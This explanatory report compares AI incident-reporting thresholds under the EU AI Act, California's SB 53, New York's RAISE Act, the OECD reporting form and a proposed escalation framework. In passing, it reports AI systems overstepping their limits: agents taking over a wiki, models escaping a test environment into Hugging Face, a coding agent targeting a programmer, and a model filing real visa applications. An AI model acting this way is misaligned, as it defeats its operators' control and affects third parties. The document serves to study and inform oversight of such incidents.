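The 272 experts could spread their points over five levels, but a reporting law either requires a company to report an incident or doesn't. Lawmakers therefore have to decide how severe a harm must be before a company has to report it. The European Union has set a very different threshold from California and New York.

### The European definition

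The EU AI Act requires some AI companies to report "serious incidents". Article 3(49), reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines these as incidents or malfunctions of an AI system that directly or indirectly lead to any of the following:

- the death of a person or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
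- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

One death is enough, but a near miss, such as a lethal dose that a pharmacist refuses to dispense, is not.

Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), harm to health can be serious if it puts someone in hospital, lengthens a hospital stay, impairs a body function even temporarily, or causes a psychological disease that interferes with daily life. This is a lower threshold than hospitals use for severe harm. England's health service, for example, would grade three extra days in hospital as moderate harm.

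Damage to property is serious if the owner can no longer use the property for its intended purpose, and the damage should exceed 5% of the purchase price. Under this test alone, destroying a €200 phone would be serious, but €2 million of damage to a building bought for €50 million would not, because it is 4% of the price. The Commission also tells companies to consider monetary value and people's livelihoods, which could reverse both results.

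The clause on fundamental rights doesn't contain the word "serious", but the Commission reads it as covering only breaches that significantly interfere with rights "on a large scale", because authorities would otherwise receive many reports that need no action. One of its examples is a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity or gender. The definition therefore uses severity for harm to health, where a single hospital stay can qualify, and something closer to burden for violations of rights, where a single violation usually doesn't.

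The AI system must also be a likely cause of the harm, but it can be an indirect cause. For example, its faulty analysis of a scan might lead a doctor to the wrong diagnosis. Companies have 15 days to report an incident, 10 days if someone has died, and two days if the incident disrupts critical infrastructure or is a "widespread infringement", which harms people's collective interests in several countries.

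### When the European duties apply

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment, to report serious incidents, usually to national authorities. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which include the most capable models, to report them to the EU's AI Office.

The duty in Article 55 has applied since August 2025, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, but in July the EU postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* says these rules will apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment. For AI in regulated products, they will apply a year later than originally planned, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Until these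 rules apply, Article 73 will probably have little practical effect.

The Commission's guidance covers only Article 73. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* said a final version should apply from August 2026, but only the draft seems to have been published so far. Providers of general-purpose models can instead follow a voluntary Code of Practice.

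Even a large company can find it hard to tell whether an incident qualifies. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) discusses a report that OpenAI sent to the Commission after its AI agents took over a dormant German wiki. Nobody had died, and there was no obvious serious damage to property. The Commission confirmed receiving the report but didn't say which article the filing fell under.

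Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, consider a clearer case, in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into part of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They conclude that OpenAI had to report this incident, but that similar ones in future may not have to be reported. One possible reason is that the Act doesn't apply to testing models before release.

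### California and New York

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models (those that take the most computing power to train), defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping to create a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Large developers have to plan for such risks, but they don't have to report a risk itself as an incident.

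What they have to report is a "critical safety incident", which can be any of four things:

- theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or tampering with them, that leads to harm such as death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

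The thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion therefore apply only to the second item. Gomez and colleagues describe them as SB 53's trigger points, but a loss of control that injures one person is also reportable. They note that deception is the only item that requires no confirmed harm. Developers have 15 days to report an incident.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires large developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The bill that the state legislature passed in 2025 defined "critical harm" as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Lawmakers later amended it to follow California's law more closely. Neither the bill's threshold of 100 nor California's threshold of 50 follows from the nature of the harms.

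### One severity field for two questions

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has designed a reporting form that any country can adopt. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) describes the form's 29 items, seven of which are mandatory. One mandatory item is severity, with the options "hazard", "serious hazard", "incident", "serious incident", "disaster" and "other".

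The OECD defines an incident as an event that has led to harm, and a hazard as one that could plausibly lead to an incident. The first two options therefore describe potential harm, and the next three describe actual harm. If the list were read as a severity ranking, a narrowly averted mass poisoning involving a chatbot would rank below a bruise caused by a delivery robot.

The form lets reporters select more than one option, so they could mark the robot's collision as both an "incident" and a "serious hazard" if it could have killed someone. But two separate fields, one for what happened and one for what could have happened, would be clearer and hardly lengthen the form. A separate, optional item covers the number of deaths, injuries and people affected and the amount of money lost, so a database could contain many "serious incidents" without showing how many people each one harmed.

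### Which of the four outputs would count

The table below applies these rules to the four outputs from the opening section. The EU column assumes that the harm occurred in Europe and that a model covered by Article 55 produced the output.

| Output | EU AI Act | California and New York | OECD form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong drug advice, one death | Yes, if the advice probably contributed | No | Serious incident |
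| Sexual deepfake of one person | Only if the victim becomes seriously ill | No | Incident or serious incident |
| Cloned voice, $5,400 lost | Probably not | No | Incident |
| False ballot deadlines | Probably not | No | Hazard or incident |

The American laws do not cover a single death from a chatbot's drug advice, because a bad answer is not a loss of control in the ordinary sense. The deepfake would meet the European definition if the victim developed a psychological disease that interfered with daily life, but not if the victim was only humiliated.

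A provider's failure to prevent large numbers of sexual deepfakes could also be reportable, as a breach of fundamental rights. Since 2 December 2026 the AI Act has banned AI systems for making realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Providers of other systems must take "reasonable and adequate" measures to prevent such images, according to the official text on EUR-Lex. One image doesn't prove that a provider failed to do this, but thousands an hour would be strong evidence.

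The voice-cloning scam doesn't fit well within a definition of property damage that seems to have been written for physical objects. The company behind a small voice-cloning tool may also have no duty to report. The total AI-related scam losses that Americans reported to the FBI for 2025 would fall short of California's $1 billion threshold, and they came from thousands of complaints rather than one incident.

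It is hard to identify a fundamental-rights obligation that one wrong answer about a ballot deadline breaches on a large scale. The Commission does list the functioning of democratic institutions among people's collective interests, but this affects only how quickly a company must report an incident that already counts as serious.

These omissions may be justified. California wrote SB 53 to give warning of catastrophes, and requiring reports of every bad answer as well would make the law less effective at that. But because of the omissions, the number of reports under these laws can't measure the total harm AI does.

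### A test with ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues wanted to know whether reporting thresholds catch the incidents they are meant to. They designed their own framework for deciding which AI incidents need an international response, drawing on rules for disease outbreaks, finance, nuclear safety and aviation. Users apply its eight criteria in order.

| Criterion | Question |
|---|---|
| 1. Causation | Did AI help cause the incident? |
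| 2. Scope | Do existing rules exempt it, as they often do for military uses? |
| 3. Immediate escalation | Did a model help with a weapon of mass destruction, did someone steal its weights, or did its developer lose control? |
| 4. Pattern | Does the incident share a cause with earlier ones? |
| 5. Harm | Has harm in a recognised category reached level 4 or 5? |
| 6. Spread | Does containing it require international coordination? |
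| 7. Irreversibility | Does permanent damage in one country affect others? |
| 8. Near miss | Did a narrowly averted incident reveal a weakness that others share? |

The third criterion doesn't require any harm. It follows a World Health Organization rule that countries must report any case of smallpox, even if nobody has died.

The researchers then worked through ten incidents on paper. In their classification, "escalate" means that countries need to coordinate a response, "alert" that they should share information or offer support, and "discard" that no international response is necessary.

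| Incident | Outcome |
|---|---|
| State-sponsored hackers use Claude Code for espionage | Escalate |
| Grok users make sexual deepfakes on a large scale | Escalate |
| Researchers get into Moltbook's exposed database | Alert |
| Chatbot users suffer psychological harm | Escalate |
| An AI coding agent publicly targets a programmer who rejected its work | Alert |
| Indian police disrupt an alleged ricin plot, with AI's role unconfirmed | Discard |
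| The Israeli military reportedly uses AI to identify targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly fails to warn police about a user who later carries out a school shooting | Discard |
| Russian military intelligence runs influence campaigns with AI-made articles | Escalate |
| A pro-Russian network plants false claims in chatbots' training data | Escalate |

The framework can exclude even terrible incidents. It excluded the targeting systems because they are military, and the shooting because AI was a possible means of detecting the danger rather than a cause of it.

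The test is useful for finding gaps in definitions, but it can't show how accurate the framework is. The same team designed the framework, chose the incidents and judged the results, and they acknowledge that other assessors might decide differently. None of the ten incidents was trivial, so the test also doesn't show how often the framework would wrongly classify a trivial incident as serious. The team didn't apply the AI Act or SB 53 to all ten incidents. Their criticisms of those laws come mainly from comparing the legal texts with what the test revealed.

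### How level 3 became an escalation

The paper seems to contradict itself about the deepfakes and the psychological harm. It says that both cases escalated under the fifth criterion, which requires level 4 or 5, once the fourth criterion had grouped them. But it also says that neither case reached level 4 in any category when the researchers used the scale's quantified descriptions. Both reached level 3 in several categories at once, and the framework has no rule for combining categories.

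The framework groups many cases of the same harm, so that assessors look at a million pictures together, but it does not add up different harms, such as lost privacy and distress.

The researchers seem to have rated the grouped deepfakes level 4 or 5 by judging the pattern as a whole instead of following the written descriptions, which don't cover the main harms. Regulators had clearly treated those harms as severe. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but this reading reconciles the two statements.

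Under a strict reading of the written scale, an incident below level 4 that crosses borders gets an alert, so both cases would drop from "escalate" to "alert". Grouping was therefore necessary but not sufficient to escalate them.

One solution is to describe levels of psychological harm, a category that the MIT tracker later added. Another is to count level 3 in three categories as level 4. This would be simpler than the drug panels' weighted sums, but anyone could raise an incident's level by splitting one harm, such as distress, into three categories.

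### Grouping incidents with a shared cause

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) already requires financial firms to add together related computer failures that have the same root cause. Gomez and colleagues list some of its thresholds, including more than 100,000 affected clients, more than 24 hours of disruption and a financial impact of over €100,000.

SB 53's catastrophic-risk threshold does not combine harm across incidents, because the harm must come from "a single incident". If the same defect killed 60 people in 60 separate incidents, the deaths would not meet the threshold of more than 50.

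The result of grouping depends on what counts as the same cause and how far back to look. In an invented example, criminals use cloned voices to steal €4,000 from each victim, and a regulator borrows DORA's €100,000 threshold.

| Incidents grouped | Cases | Total loss | Report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | €4,000 | No |
| Same gang, six months | 15 | €60,000 | No |
| Same voice-cloning tool, one month | 10 | €40,000 | No |
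| Same voice-cloning tool, six months | 60 | €240,000 | Yes |
| Any voice-cloning tool, six months | 400 | €1,600,000 | Yes |

Grouping harms by tool makes the most sense if the purpose of reporting is to get the company to fix the tool. Grouping every voice-cloning scam together would always trigger a report, but the report wouldn't identify anyone who could act on it. A company that chooses its own definition of "the same cause" can choose one narrow enough to avoid reporting, so the regulator needs to set the definition in advance.

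A grouped total measures burden, so a report should also give the loss per person.

In practice, it is hard to find the cases that belong together. The 60 victims may have gone to different banks and police forces, and most won't know which tool the criminals used. If several companies' models are involved, the companies would have to share data. Even shared data would not have revealed the Russian campaigns in the stress test. Intelligence agencies, journalists and independent auditors pieced those together from outside.

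### Monitoring a rate against a tolerance

Some harms never form separate incidents that could be grouped. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Many of them would have been ill anyway, so the figure doesn't measure how many people ChatGPT harmed. But if chatbots make some of them worse, the harm happens every week in many countries.

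An ordinary reporting threshold works badly for a harm that occurs constantly. If the harm counts as an international incident, there will be so many reports that people learn to ignore them, but if it doesn't, regulators won't be told about it. Gomez and colleagues therefore propose that companies monitor the rate of harm and report when it rises abnormally, as banks do with fraud losses.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot has 500 million weekly users and that 7 in every 10,000, or 350,000 people, show signs of a crisis. The regulator requires a report if the rate rises more than 20% above this baseline, to over 8.4 in 10,000. After an update, the rate rises to 9 in 10,000, or 450,000 people, so the company has to report the increase. The regulator gets one report about a change that the company can investigate, instead of hundreds of thousands of reports about individual users.

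Depending on its details, the rule can miss large increases in harm. If the chatbot's users double to a billion and the rate stays at 7 in 10,000, the number of people in crisis doubles to 700,000 without exceeding the 20% tolerance. If the company resets its baseline every quarter and the rate rises by 10% each time, the rate also stays within the tolerance, but after two years it has reached 15 in 10,000, more than double where it started. A fixed baseline would catch this gradual rise, and a second limit on the number of people affected would catch the growth in users.

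Basing a tolerance on the current rate also means accepting the current amount of harm. The Bank of England's rules avoid this by requiring firms to define when a disruption becomes intolerable. For chatbots, someone would have to decide how many psychiatric crises are intolerable, which is a value judgment that monitoring cannot settle. Without agreed limits, each developer will set its own.

The method also needs far more data than public incident databases contain. If a database receives an average of nine reports of some harm per quarter, random variation alone will push the count more than 20% above average in about 29% of quarters. A chatbot company with millions of conversations doesn't have this problem, but it can create a false trend by changing how it detects a crisis. England's new hospital reporting system had a similar effect when it made the number of severe injuries appear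 to double.

Companies also measure different things. OpenAI counts risk factors for psychosis, mania and suicidal thoughts, while Anthropic has studied "disempowerment potential" in conversations with Claude. Gomez and colleagues want companies to agree on definitions first, then monitor continuously, and only then set tolerances. This order is sensible, but it means no useful alarm will exist for some time.

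### Who would send the reports

Developers are often the only people who can see that something has gone wrong, but they have the least to gain by reporting it. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) argues that the RAISE Act gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting. It recommends reducing the burden of reporting and setting standards for what a report contains. It also argues that the duty to report should extend to others in the supply chain, because developers can't observe what people do with models that anyone can download.

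Detailed reports can hurt a company in court. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, notes that a candid account of what failed, and when the company knew, is as valuable to someone suing the company as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. Under the EU's Code of Practice, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. That removes one reason not to report, but it doesn't stop anyone from using the facts in the report.

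Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed reporting in nine American industries and found that systems rarely both help people learn from mistakes and hold companies responsible. A company that fears a fine is less likely to volunteer information. They suggest separate systems for the two purposes, as in aviation, where the US regulator runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of staff. By one estimate, 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife reach the regulator's systems, compared with the 6% of patient harms that staff reported at the Swedish hospital. However, a bird strike is much easier to notice than an AI harm such as a worsening delusion.

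The US government has begun to build a voluntary channel for reporting incidents that hurt nobody. Guidance that federal agencies published in October 2026 covers cases in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls, whether or not they affect anyone else. It defines near misses separately. Hoefer gives the example of a model that Anthropic was testing on a practice government form. When the form didn't load, the model found the real one on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications. Officials processed none of them, so the episode would not have met a threshold based on deaths, injuries or damage.
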